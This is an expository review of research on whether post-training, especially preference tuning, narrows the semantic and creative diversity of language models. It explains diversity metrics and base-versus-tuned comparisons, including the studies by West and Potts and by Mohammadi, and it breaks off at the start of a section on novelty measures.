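# Evidence that preference tuning reduces the creative and semantic diversity of language models

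## Base models, tuned models and the claim that tuning narrows their output

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it only to predict text, using a huge body of writing. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. The assistants that most people use are *tuned models*, which developers make by training base models further on instructions, example answers and judgments of quality. This further training is called *post-training*.

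Since at least 2023, researchers have reported that when a tuned model gets the same open-ended request many times, such as for a short story or a piece of advice, its answers tend to resemble one another more than the base model's do. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) take this as given and ask where in training the loss of diversity occurs.

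### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Olmo 3, an openly released model family, was trained this way on about 6 trillion tokens and then on a further 100 billion from a second mixture of data. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so pretraining rewards varied predictions where the text itself varies. For example, if half the passages with a certain opening lead to a wedding and half to a funeral, the best prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half.

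Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer worth imitating, and apply the same penalty to the answer's tokens, so that training now rewards resemblance to these demonstrations. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete recipe of this kind for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 939,344 SFT prompts ranging from real users' conversations to synthetic mathematics problems. Other language models often write the answers. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 learns from about 2.3 million worked solutions by just two other models, while the "Instruct" version starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and adds examples from a wider set of sources. Karouzos and colleagues point out that when the demonstrations vary little, SFT rewards the model for matching that narrow range.

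Preference tuning uses a different signal: which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then generates answers of its own, and the training shifts it towards those with high predicted scores, with a penalty for straying from the SFT model. In symbols, let π(y | x) be the probability that the tuned model gives to answer y for prompt x, and π₀ the same for the SFT model. Training seeks the π with the highest average reward r(x, y), minus β times the divergence of π from π₀. The exact solution is

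π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Two answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before tuning. When β is small, however, even a modest difference in reward changes that ratio greatly. At β = 0.1, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.5 higher, it ends up about 150 times as likely as the other. The formula allows varied output if the reward model rates many different answers similarly, and real training only approximates the formula.

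*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) addresses the same problem with fewer components. DPO trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It also doesn't generate new answers during training, which *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, highlights as an advantage. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the SFT model's probabilities as the baseline. Both methods score single answers or single pairs, and neither rewards a set of answers for being varied.

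The preferences can come from models or heuristics instead of people. Lambert and colleagues built 354,192 preference examples, many of them by comparing their SFT model's answers with those of other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs from a heuristic, another 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 more from longer conversations.

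Many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer, for instance whether the final number is right or the text has exactly three paragraphs, and the model receives a fixed reward only if the answer passes. No such check exists for the quality of a story, so RLVR affects creative writing mostly indirectly.

Not every model goes through every stage. Lambert and colleagues trace the older recipe, SFT followed by preference tuning, to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). One experimental branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Papers nonetheless tend to use one word for all tuned models. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025),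 for example, calls Llama-3-8B "base" and Llama-3-8B-Instruct "aligned". Readers can attribute a finding about "aligned" models to preference tuning only if they know which stages the models went through and can separate the effects of each.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. A different pick near the start can change the rest of the answer, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

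Two settings govern the draw. *Temperature*, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that a model has to continue "Time is a" and has only four candidates, with the invented probabilities in the middle column:

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| thief | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| worm | 6% | 15% | 21% |
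| sandwich | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and high ones give less likely tokens a better chance. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, so any given model repeats the same answer to the same prompt. The other setting, *top-p*, excludes the least likely tokens. The software adds up the probabilities, starting with the most likely token, until the total reaches p, then draws only from the tokens it has counted. In this example, a top-p of 0.9 excludes "sandwich" at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it also excludes "worm", because the first two words already cover 93 per cent of the probability.

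Diversity therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, so a fair comparison has to hold the settings fixed or show that they do not account for the difference. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 answers to each prompt at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 from every model they test. The developers of the Olmo 3 base model recommend T = 1.0, so the shared settings could put it at a disadvantage. Karouzos and colleagues found that their settings lower the base model's semantic diversity by 11 per cent on average, compared with T = 1.0 and top-p 0.7. This check changes both temperature and top-p, so it bounds the effect of this particular choice of settings but does not isolate the effect of temperature.

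### What the claim says

The claim is that, over a range of prompts, a tuned model's answers to the same prompt are closer in meaning, on average, than the base model's. For each comparison, both models answer one prompt the same number of times under one pair of settings, and the distance in meaning is averaged over every two answers from the same model.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares base and tuned Llama 3.1 models on a simple task with no literary content, picking a random integer from 0 to 10. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid replies from each model. Ideally, each of the eleven numbers would appear equally often. The base model came much closer to this than any of its four tuned versions, and Meta's own tuned version replied "7" most of the time. The base model's most common reply was also 7, but by a far smaller margin,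 so West and Potts suggest that tuning may exaggerate an existing bias.

West and Potts tested whether a higher temperature would make the tuned models' replies as uniform as the base models'. Using the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, they raised each tuned model's temperature until its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, as measured by entropy. On this task, the tuned models' replies were still further from uniform than the base models', because much of the extra randomness went to tokens that were not valid numbers.

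Although some descriptions of it are broader, the claim concerns only *per-prompt diversity*, the differences among repeated answers to one request. A model could give nearly identical answers to each prompt and still respond very differently to different prompts, or it could vary its plots while keeping to one style. The claim also doesn't imply that the lost variety was valuable. A tuned model's answers to an arithmetic problem may agree because they are correct. The claim matters more for a poem or a contested moral question, where no single answer should get all the probability.

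### Three comparisons

Much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from studies that compare different things.

Comparing a **tuned model with its own base model** shows the overall effect of post-training. West and Potts test four tuned versions of the same base model: one with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, one with the full Tülu 3 recipe, and Meta's own tuned version. Because the versions share a base model, differences between base and tuned output cannot come from different pretraining data. But a researcher who compares only the base model and the final tuned model cannot tell whether SFT, preference tuning or a later stage caused the difference.

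Measuring what preference tuning adds requires comparing a **preference-tuned model with the SFT-only model** it started from. Both follow instructions, so they can receive the same prompt in the same format. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* is an early study of this kind, covering two base models on summarisation and instruction following. The result of such a comparison depends on the starting point. If SFT has already removed most of the variety, preference tuning has little left to remove, so a small further drop would not show that the method is harmless in general.

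Comparing a **tuned model with human writers** is of more practical interest, because it tests whether a reader, teacher or editor would see less variety if a model did the writing. It gives little evidence about whether tuning is the cause, since the base model might also be less varied than people. The samples also differ in kind, because a hundred human stories usually have close to a hundred authors, each with a separate life and vocabulary, while a hundred stories from one model are repeated draws from a single source. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when one system replaces many writers, but a poor test of whether the system is less inventive than any one of them.

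The apparent effect of preference tuning can depend heavily on what the tuned model is compared with. Suppose that people score 0.60 on some scale of diversity, the base model 0.50, the SFT model 0.30 and the preference-tuned model 0.28. The preference-tuned model then scores 0.32 below people and 0.22 below the base model, but preference tuning accounts for only the 0.02 gap between it and the SFT model. Quoting either of the larger gaps as the effect of preference tuning would overstate that effect more than tenfold.

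### The difficulty of prompting a base model

The comparison with the base model is also the hardest to run fairly. A base model continues text, so if it is given only the line "Write a story about a lighthouse", it may write a story, but it may also write a second writing exercise, since such lines often appear in lists of exercises. Researchers have to write an opening that the kind of text they want would naturally follow.

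Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried three openings to get metaphors from base models. The first was a plain lead-in ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is ..."). The second put three well-known metaphors before the unfinished line, and the third began like an assistant's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help." The choice of opening alone changed how varied the metaphors were, so they left base models out of their main comparison of training stages and examined them separately.

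West and Potts compare base and tuned models directly, and their appendix describes the method. Each tuned model receives the request inside its own chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The base model receives plain text, sometimes reworded to read less like a command. They also discard output in the wrong form and keep sampling until they have enough, for instance 20 poems of exactly four lines on each topic. These choices are sensible and probably unavoidable, but they mean that the two sides differ in prompt as well as in training, and that the base model's score describes only the output that passed the filter. Without a filter, rambling and nonsense can raise the diversity score, because they also differ widely from one another.

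Recent base models may also show the influence of tuning, because their training text comes partly from a web that now contains a good deal of chatbot writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out such material in the training data of newer base models such as Llama or Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. If a base model has already picked up some of the chatbots' habits, comparing it with a tuned model will understate the effect of tuning.

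Researchers have worked around these difficulties in different ways. Some compare answers from the base and tuned versions of one model on creative tasks or open questions, others follow a model from checkpoint to checkpoint, and a few train the models themselves so that only the tuning method varies. Other studies don't use base models, and instead compare generated stories with human ones, look for repetition in large collections of poems and jokes, or study people who brainstorm with a model's help. Some studies count only the good answers, or change the prompt and the sampling settings to see whether the gap changes. Nearly all of this work depends on a numerical measure of how different the answers in a set are.

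## How the diversity of a set of answers is measured

To measure diversity, researchers usually collect several answers to one prompt, reduce the differences among them to a single number, and average that number over many prompts. If Pᵢ is the set of answers to prompt i, and there are m prompts, then

average diversity = (1/m) × Σᵢ Div(Pᵢ)

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out this scheme, in which Div can stand for any measure of diversity, whether it compares words or meanings. The choice of measure can determine whether diversity appears to rise or fall. In Olmo 3, for instance, post-training raises a common measure of variety in wording on some tasks while variety in meaning falls.

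The average above is per-prompt diversity. Measuring *across-prompt diversity* requires a different sample, with one answer to each of many prompts. A model that puts a grieving lighthouse keeper into every story, whatever the request, has low across-prompt diversity. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, make a similar distinction for chatbots, between the variety of several responses to one message and the variety of responses over a whole test set. Some across-prompt diversity comes from the prompts themselves, so a comparison of two models has to use the same prompts for both. Averaging over all pairs of answers, pooled across prompts, measures across-prompt diversity almost entirely, because with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, only about 0.2 per cent of pairs come from the same prompt.

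### Embedding distance and the Vendi Score

The most common measure of semantic diversity uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. An embedding model converts each of the n answers into such a list, e. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The *mean pairwise cosine distance* is

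D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over every pair i < j

For sixteen answers, the score is an average over 120 pairs. A score of 0 means the embedding model represents all the answers identically, and a score near 1 means they have almost nothing in common. Tevet and Berant (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that the same averaging works with any score of similarity between two texts.

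An average over pairs says nothing about how the similarities are arranged. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, takes the arrangement into account. They adapted it from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population's species serves as its effective number of species. Ten equally common species give 10, and the number falls towards 1 as one species takes over. Generated answers don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from a table of similarities, S, with one row and one column for each answer and 1s on the diagonal. They divide S by n and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are n numbers, none of them negative, that add up to one. Each can be read roughly as the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. Then

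Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The score is 1 when all answers are identical and n when every pair has a similarity of zero.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two sets of four very short stories. Set A has two copies of a story about a shipwreck and two copies of an unrelated story about a wedding. Set B has four different stories that share some material, and every pair has a similarity of 1/3.

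Four stories make six pairs. In set A, the two pairs of copies have a distance of 0 and the other four pairs have a distance of 1, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.67. In set B, all six pairs have a distance of 1 − 1/3, so the mean is also 0.67.

In the table S for set A, the two copies of each story form a block of 1s, and all other entries are 0. Each block has the eigenvalues 2 and 0, so dividing the eigenvalues of S by n = 4 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.693, and the Vendi Score is the exponential of this entropy, which is 2.

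For set B, S has 1 on the diagonal and 1/3 everywhere else. Each row sums to 2, so 2 is an eigenvalue, and the other three eigenvalues are each 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Dividing the eigenvalues by 4 gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6 = 1.242, and its exponential is 3.46.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances of the six pairs | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 each |
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
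| Eigenvalues of S/n | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 3.46 |

The mean distance does not show that half of set A is repetition. The Vendi Score does, but it barely reflects the similarity within set B. If all four stories end with the keeper drowning, a reader will probably notice, yet set B scores 3.46, close to the maximum of 4. The mean also depends on whether each answer is paired with itself. Friedman and Dieng's version includes these pairs, which lowers the result to 0.5 for both sets, so averages from different papers may not be comparable.

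Friedman and Dieng found the same disagreement in real data from models that propose new molecules. One of the models tested ranked among the most varied by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi Score. Its molecules were unlike one another on average but included clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

The Vendi Score also depends on how common each answer is. Nine copies of one story and a single unrelated story score 1.38, although the set contains two distinct stories. Whether the rare story should count for more depends on the purpose, so *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with an adjustable setting called the order. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and an infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates.

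The similarity function matters at least as much as the formula. Friedman and Dieng warn that a function that is too sensitive makes every set look diverse, and one that is not sensitive enough makes every set look uniform. One of their tests measured similarity by overlap in wording. Sets of five captions that people wrote for the same photograph scored 4.88 out of a possible 5, which rates them as almost completely different despite their shared subject. Karouzos and colleagues compute both the mean distance and the Vendi Score from the same embeddings, and caution that agreement between the two is expected and is not independent confirmation.

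### Measures of wording

Older measures compare the words themselves. *Distinct* is the number of different words in a text or set of texts, U, divided by the total number of words, T. Researchers also apply it to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. The *expectation-adjusted* version (EAD) divides U by the number of different words that T random draws from a vocabulary of V words would produce:

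EAD = U / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ] )

If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, 100 draws produce about 95 different words and 1,000 draws produce about 632. Distinct therefore drops from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the words are generated in the same way, while EAD is about 1 in both cases. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) compared the two scores on collections of dialogue and social-media posts. As the samples got longer, Distinct fell roughly in a straight line and EAD stayed steady.

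*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAD independent of length, but this depends on the choice of the vocabulary size V. Karouzos and colleagues take V from the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. With V at 100,000, a common size today, the share of different tokens expected from a uniform random draw falls only from 99.5 per cent in a text of 1,000 tokens to 95.2 per cent in one of 10,000. Real writing repeats words like "the" and "and" much sooner, so for single tokens the correction removes only a small part of the effect of length.

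When researchers apply Distinct and EAD to a pooled set of answers, the metrics also don't distinguish phrases repeated within one answer from phrases repeated across answers. A model that keeps repeating itself within an answer can therefore get a low diversity score even if no two of its answers are alike.

*Jaccard overlap* avoids this by comparing answers two at a time. It divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number that appear in either. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance. "The keeper lost his son" and "The keeper lost his dog" share four of six words, so their distance is 0.33. "The keeper lost his son" and "A lighthouse man's boy drowned" share none, so their distance is 1, even though they tell much the same story.

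### Contradictions, clusters and judges

Stasaski and Hearst measured meaning with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In Karouzos and colleagues' version, a classifier estimates the probability of each relation for a pair of answers, in both orders. The similarity s of the pair is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over the two orders, and

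NLI diversity = 1 − the mean of s over all pairs

A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means that they are unrelated, and a score above 1 means that they contradict one another more than they agree. The score can detect differences that embedding distance may miss, such as when two pieces of advice use similar language to recommend opposite things. It is harder to interpret for fiction, because a story in which the keeper drowns does not contradict one in which he survives. The classifier was also trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, the third with the third and so on. An extra sentence near the start of one answer can then misalign everything after it.

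Another approach is to group the answers that a user would regard as the same, and count the groups. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) do this in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of prompts that allow many good answers. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes their score, distinct_k, as the number of equivalence classes among k answers, and reports that Zhang's team annotated 1,100 pairs of answers from a range of models. In the worked example, set A has two groups. Set B has four groups if a similarity of 1/3 is too low for two answers to count as the same, and one group otherwise.

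The share of different answers is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of answers. Suppose a model chooses evenly among ten plots. Five stories will contain about 4.1 different plots on average, and twenty stories about 8.8, so the share of different plots falls from 82 to 44 per cent even though the model is the same. Shypula and colleagues had this problem when they counted only valid computer programs, because the number of valid programs varied from prompt to prompt, so they switched to an average over pairs of programs.

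Shypula and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they produce the same outputs when run on the same inputs. Stories have no such exact test, so the researchers ask a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate how much two stories overlap in concept and theme. To limit the cost, they draw 32 random pairs from each set. They also note that few studies have examined how reliably language models judge the diversity of text written by language models.

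People can judge diversity instead, but this costs more. In pilot tests with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses, and many current studies collect more than ten for each prompt. Asking raters to score the whole set once also worked better than asking them to score every pair and averaging the scores, and it cost about a third as much.

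### Tests of the measures against human judgment

Tevet and Berant ran the best-known test of these measures before chat assistants became common. They reasoned that if they deliberately changed the diversity of a set of answers, a good measure should change with it. Their three tasks were ending a short story, replying to an online comment and completing a three-word opening.

In one experiment, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of a language model. Distinct n-grams had rank correlations with temperature of 0.76 for story endings, 0.89 for replies and 0.91 for completions. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the sets in the same order.) Human ratings of diversity had lower correlations, at 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly alters the wording, because if it had mainly changed what the texts said, human ratings should have tracked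 it at least as well as a count of words.

The other experiment separated wording from meaning. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. They then chose one of their own responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. Both sets varied in wording, but only one varied in content. Other workers rated the sets, and Tevet and Berant calculated how well each measure distinguished the two kinds:

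| Rank correlation with diversity of content | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Because each set was labelled only high or low, even a measure that separated the two kinds perfectly would normally reach only about 0.87. Human raters came close to that limit on story endings. Distinct n-grams did poorly on replies and completions, where high and low sets both scored close to the maximum.

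These results are a good reason to distrust claims about meaning that rest on n-grams alone, and they moderately support using embeddings. They don't show how well embeddings work on current models, because the texts were very short, people wrote the ones that tested content, and the two kinds of set were made as different as possible. A study of tuned models has to detect smaller differences between much longer texts. Shypula and colleagues add that the embedding models were mostly trained on human writing and that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet checked whether distances between embeddings reflect substantive differences in language models' output.

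Some studies of creativity use a related measure, *n-gram novelty*, which counts the word sequences in a text that do not occur in the model's training data. It doesn't measure diversity, since a model could repeat the same new phrase in every answer. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Death of the Novel(ty)* that it is also an unreliable measure of creativity. They collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers, who judged whether expressions in human and machine-written passages were novel, made sense and suited their context. The writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if its n-gram novelty was higher, but about 91 per cent of expressions in the top quarter for novelty were not judged creative. In text from open-source language models, but not in human writing, expressions with higher novelty also tended to fit their context less well.

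Saakyan and colleagues found that a language model's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than an n-gram measure did, on a dataset outside their own. This favours model judges over n-grams but doesn't show that they are reliable in general. Karouzos and colleagues use a model to judge the quality of stories, but treat its scores as background to their findings on diversity. They cite *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) for the known limitations of such judges on creative and value-laden tasks.

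### Incoherent answers score as diverse

None of the measures of distance or wording accounts for the quality of the answers. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can score highly on the Vendi Score, average dissimilarity and n-gram diversity. They recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside diversity.

Unusable answers can inflate measured diversity, which affects comparisons of base and tuned models because base models produce more unusable text. Shypula and colleagues show this with three Llama 3.1 models on open-ended programming tasks. The base model looks the most diverse by embedding distance alone, but only a very small proportion of its programs are valid. Part of any measured loss of diversity after tuning may therefore be a loss of failed answers. Some researchers discard bad answers or give them less weight, which can change the ranking of the models.

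NLI diversity cannot always distinguish a real range of opinions from incoherence. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo 3 gives answers to contested questions that contradict one another on balance, but they could not determine which of the two explained the contradictions.

In Tevet and Berant's pilot, human raters gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. In the main experiments, workers therefore rated the quality of one response first and were then told to ignore quality when rating diversity. Without a step like this, raters could judge a tuned model's answers to be more diverse because they are better written.

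### Length shifts many scores

Tuned and base models often write answers of different lengths, which can look like a difference in diversity. If one model's stories are twice as long as another's, the longer stories will tend to have a lower Distinct score even when the plots and vocabulary are equally varied.

Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) show in *Diverse, not Short* that using such a score to choose training data can favour short answers. They had language models write five-sentence stories and measured the diversity of each by its entropy, a score based on the probabilities that the model gives to the words. Longer stories had lower entropy and also got lower scores from the reward model used to assess quality, so filtering for quality would not have corrected the bias. The researchers then reproduced an existing method that builds preference pairs by favouring high-entropy answers.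 In the 3,000 pairs with the largest gains in entropy, the preferred story was on average 50 words shorter than the rejected one. A model trained on those pairs could learn to write shorter stories as much as more varied ones. When the researchers required the two stories in a pair to be within five words of each other in length, the average difference fell to about one word.

One proposed score, Diversity Decile, adjusts for length. A simpler precaution is to choose tasks that restrict length. Karouzos and colleagues include summarisation partly for this reason, and they also report that output length does not explain how their models rank on diversity.

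## Creative writing by base and tuned versions of the same model

Several developers publish both a base model and the tuned model made from it, so researchers can compare the two on the same writing task without training anything themselves. Two studies of this kind, one on short poems and one on invented customers and short biographies, found the tuned versions more predictable. Studies of novelty, meaning how much of a text is new relative to existing writing, have found conflicting effects of tuning.

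### Poems by Llama 3.1

West and Potts examined a complaint from the editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI-written poetry, who said that newer, more heavily tuned models write worse poems. They used the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 because the smaller ones were less reliable at writing poems of the required length. GPT-4 generated a list of everyday topics, and each model wrote four-line poems on them. West and Potts kept three models for human judging: the base model, Meta's tuned version and the version tuned with the full Tülu 3 recipe. They picked five poems at random from each model on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

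West and Potts ran the judging as a contest, reasoning that people usually judge art by its best examples, not its average. Workers recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, saw two poems at a time and chose the more original one. In separate tasks, workers chose the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred. West and Potts ranked the poems from these choices using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. The basic model gives each poem a strength s, sets the probability that poem i beats poem j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), and finds the strengths that best fit the observed choices. Four topics and three questions made twelve contests, each with 15 poems and 60 comparisons.

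| Contests won, out of four | Base | Meta's tuned version | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If all three models had been equally likely to win, the base model would have won all four originality contests about once in 81 tries. The evidence is still weak, because each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, and the base model could have won with one outstanding poem and four dull ones.

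The workers did not particularly like originality. Across the contests, a poem's preference rank had an average correlation of −0.08 with its originality rank and 0.34 with its pleasantness rank. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. West and Potts suggest that tuned models favour pleasantness over originality because developers train them on preferences like these. That is plausible, but 0.34 is a modest correlation, and the contests did not involve the preference data that Meta or the Tülu team used.

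The contest also doesn't directly measure how much a model's poems differ from one another. It may do so indirectly, since ten of the fifteen poems in each contest came from tuned models, and a base poem would stand out if those ten were alike. The poems in the appendix suggest many were. All five of the sleep poems by Meta's tuned model begin with the word "Softly", and its five coffee poems share two opening lines. The base model's ten poems on the same topics all open differently, and its winning coffee poem is about adenosine and synapses. These samples are only an illustration, because West and Potts did not calculate a diversity score for the poems, and they credit two of the coffee poems to different tuned models in the main text and the appendix.

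As with the random numbers, the base model did better than the tuned ones at rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see each model's move probabilities.

West and Potts also compared performance on tasks that require unpredictability with scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on standard benchmarks. Models with higher leaderboard scores tended to do worse on the unpredictable tasks. For this comparison they name the random number tasks and the games, so the result does not establish that models with higher benchmark scores write worse poetry. All the models come from the Llama 3.1 family. If tuning raises benchmark scores and separately makes output more predictable, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other. West and Potts leave open whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

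### Customers and biographies by Llama 2

In an earlier study, *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Meta's chat version of it. Mohammadi defined creativity as diversity of wording and meaning, and ran three experiments, all at a temperature of 1.0.

The first experiment used the models to simulate customers, as marketers sometimes do. Mohammadi had noticed that tuned models kept producing the same few people. Each model generated 100 customers, one at a time, with a name, age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and personality type. It also wrote each customer's review of an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

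| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Nationalities | A wide range | American, Chinese, a few Mexican |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Average length of review | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Sentiment of reviews (−1 to +1) | −0.75 to +0.97 | Nearly all close to +1 |

Length and style are unlikely to explain the narrow range of ages and personality types, because they have little effect on either. The sentiment scores are weaker evidence. Mohammadi calculated them with VADER, which adds up the positive and negative words in a text and scales the total to between −1 and +1. A long favourable review will therefore score closer to +1 than a short one with the same opinion, and the tuned model's reviews were four times as long. Mohammadi also grouped the reviews' sentences by their embeddings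 and found 14 clusters for the base model and 6 for the tuned one. Several of the tuned model's clusters consisted of stock phrases, such as those calling the machine a game changer.

In the second experiment, each model wrote 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", the start of a sentence about the American computing pioneer. The average similarity between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the tuned model. These figures mostly reflect wording, although Mohammadi presents them as a difference in meaning. They come from TF-IDF, a method that turns each text into a list with one number for every word in the collection. The number is higher when the word is frequent in that text and rare in the others. The similarity of two texts is the cosine between their lists, so two biographies that state the same facts in different words can score close to 0.

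The experiment's evidence on meaning is a two-dimensional map of the continuations' embeddings, which Mohammadi made with t-SNE. The tuned model's continuations formed four separate groups, while the base model's were scattered. This suggests that the tuned model had about four standard biographies. The map cannot show how different they were in content, because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

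Mohammadi then tried to divert the tuned model from one of its standard biographies by changing "She was" to "She was not" in the opening. The model wrote a few unlikely words that fit the change, then returned to one of its usual descriptions. He compares this to an attractor, a state to which a physical system returns after a disturbance, and reports that the base model showed nothing similar even at low temperatures. He doesn't report how often the tuned model did this.

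The third experiment looked at the probabilities behind the words. Each model wrote 100 continuations of "Steve is the CEO of a startup company", up to 64 tokens long. At each step, Mohammadi took the five most likely tokens and calculated their entropy in bits:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, summed over the five tokens

H is 0 when one token has all the probability and 2.32 when the five are equally likely. It averaged 1.48 for the base model and 0.96 for the tuned model. This doesn't support Mohammadi's conclusion that a model with such low entropy cannot produce answers that differ in meaning. A model that chose evenly among a thousand plots with its first token, and had no choice after that, would have an average entropy below 0.2 bits over 64 tokens, yet two of its stories would rarely have the same plot.

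Mohammadi attributes the narrowing to RLHF and illustrates this with a toy example. A model chooses between two names for a chatbot, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with 0.4. After two updates, the probability of the better name rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and nothing in the example stops it from rising further. He acknowledges that real training includes safeguards that the example omits. One is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the exact solution for RLHF, with the penalty's weight β set to 0.3, the probability of the better name would settle at about 88 per cent.

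### Differences between the released versions

None of these experiments can confirm that RLHF is the cause. Llama 2's chat version went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, and its RLHF stage combined two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The supervised fine-tuning or either reward model could have narrowed its output. The uniformly cheerful reviews, for instance, might come from training the model to avoid offence rather than from any preference for one kind of writing.

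West and Potts had versions of Llama 3.1 that would have helped to separate the effects of the training stages, including one with only supervised fine-tuning, but they entered only fully tuned versions in the poetry contest. Karouzos and colleagues address this gap more directly by comparing stories from successive stages of training.

The base and tuned models were also sometimes prompted differently. West and Potts gave Meta's tuned model, but not the base model, a preliminary message describing it as an expert at following human instructions, which could encourage safe, conventional poems. Mohammadi used the chat template only in the customer experiment. In the other two experiments, both models received the same text without the template, so the tuned model wasn't prompted in the format in which it learned to answer.

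### Two ways to measure novelty

Novelty is separate from per-prompt diversity, but many papers treat both as signs of creativity. Two of these papers report opposite effects of tuning on novelty.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, propose the *Creativity Index*, which measures how much of a text could be pieced together from phrases on the web. For a given minimum length L, a word counts as unique if it is not part of any run of L or more words that also occurs in a large reference collection of existing text. The text's L-uniqueness is the share of its words that are unique, and the Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of values of L.

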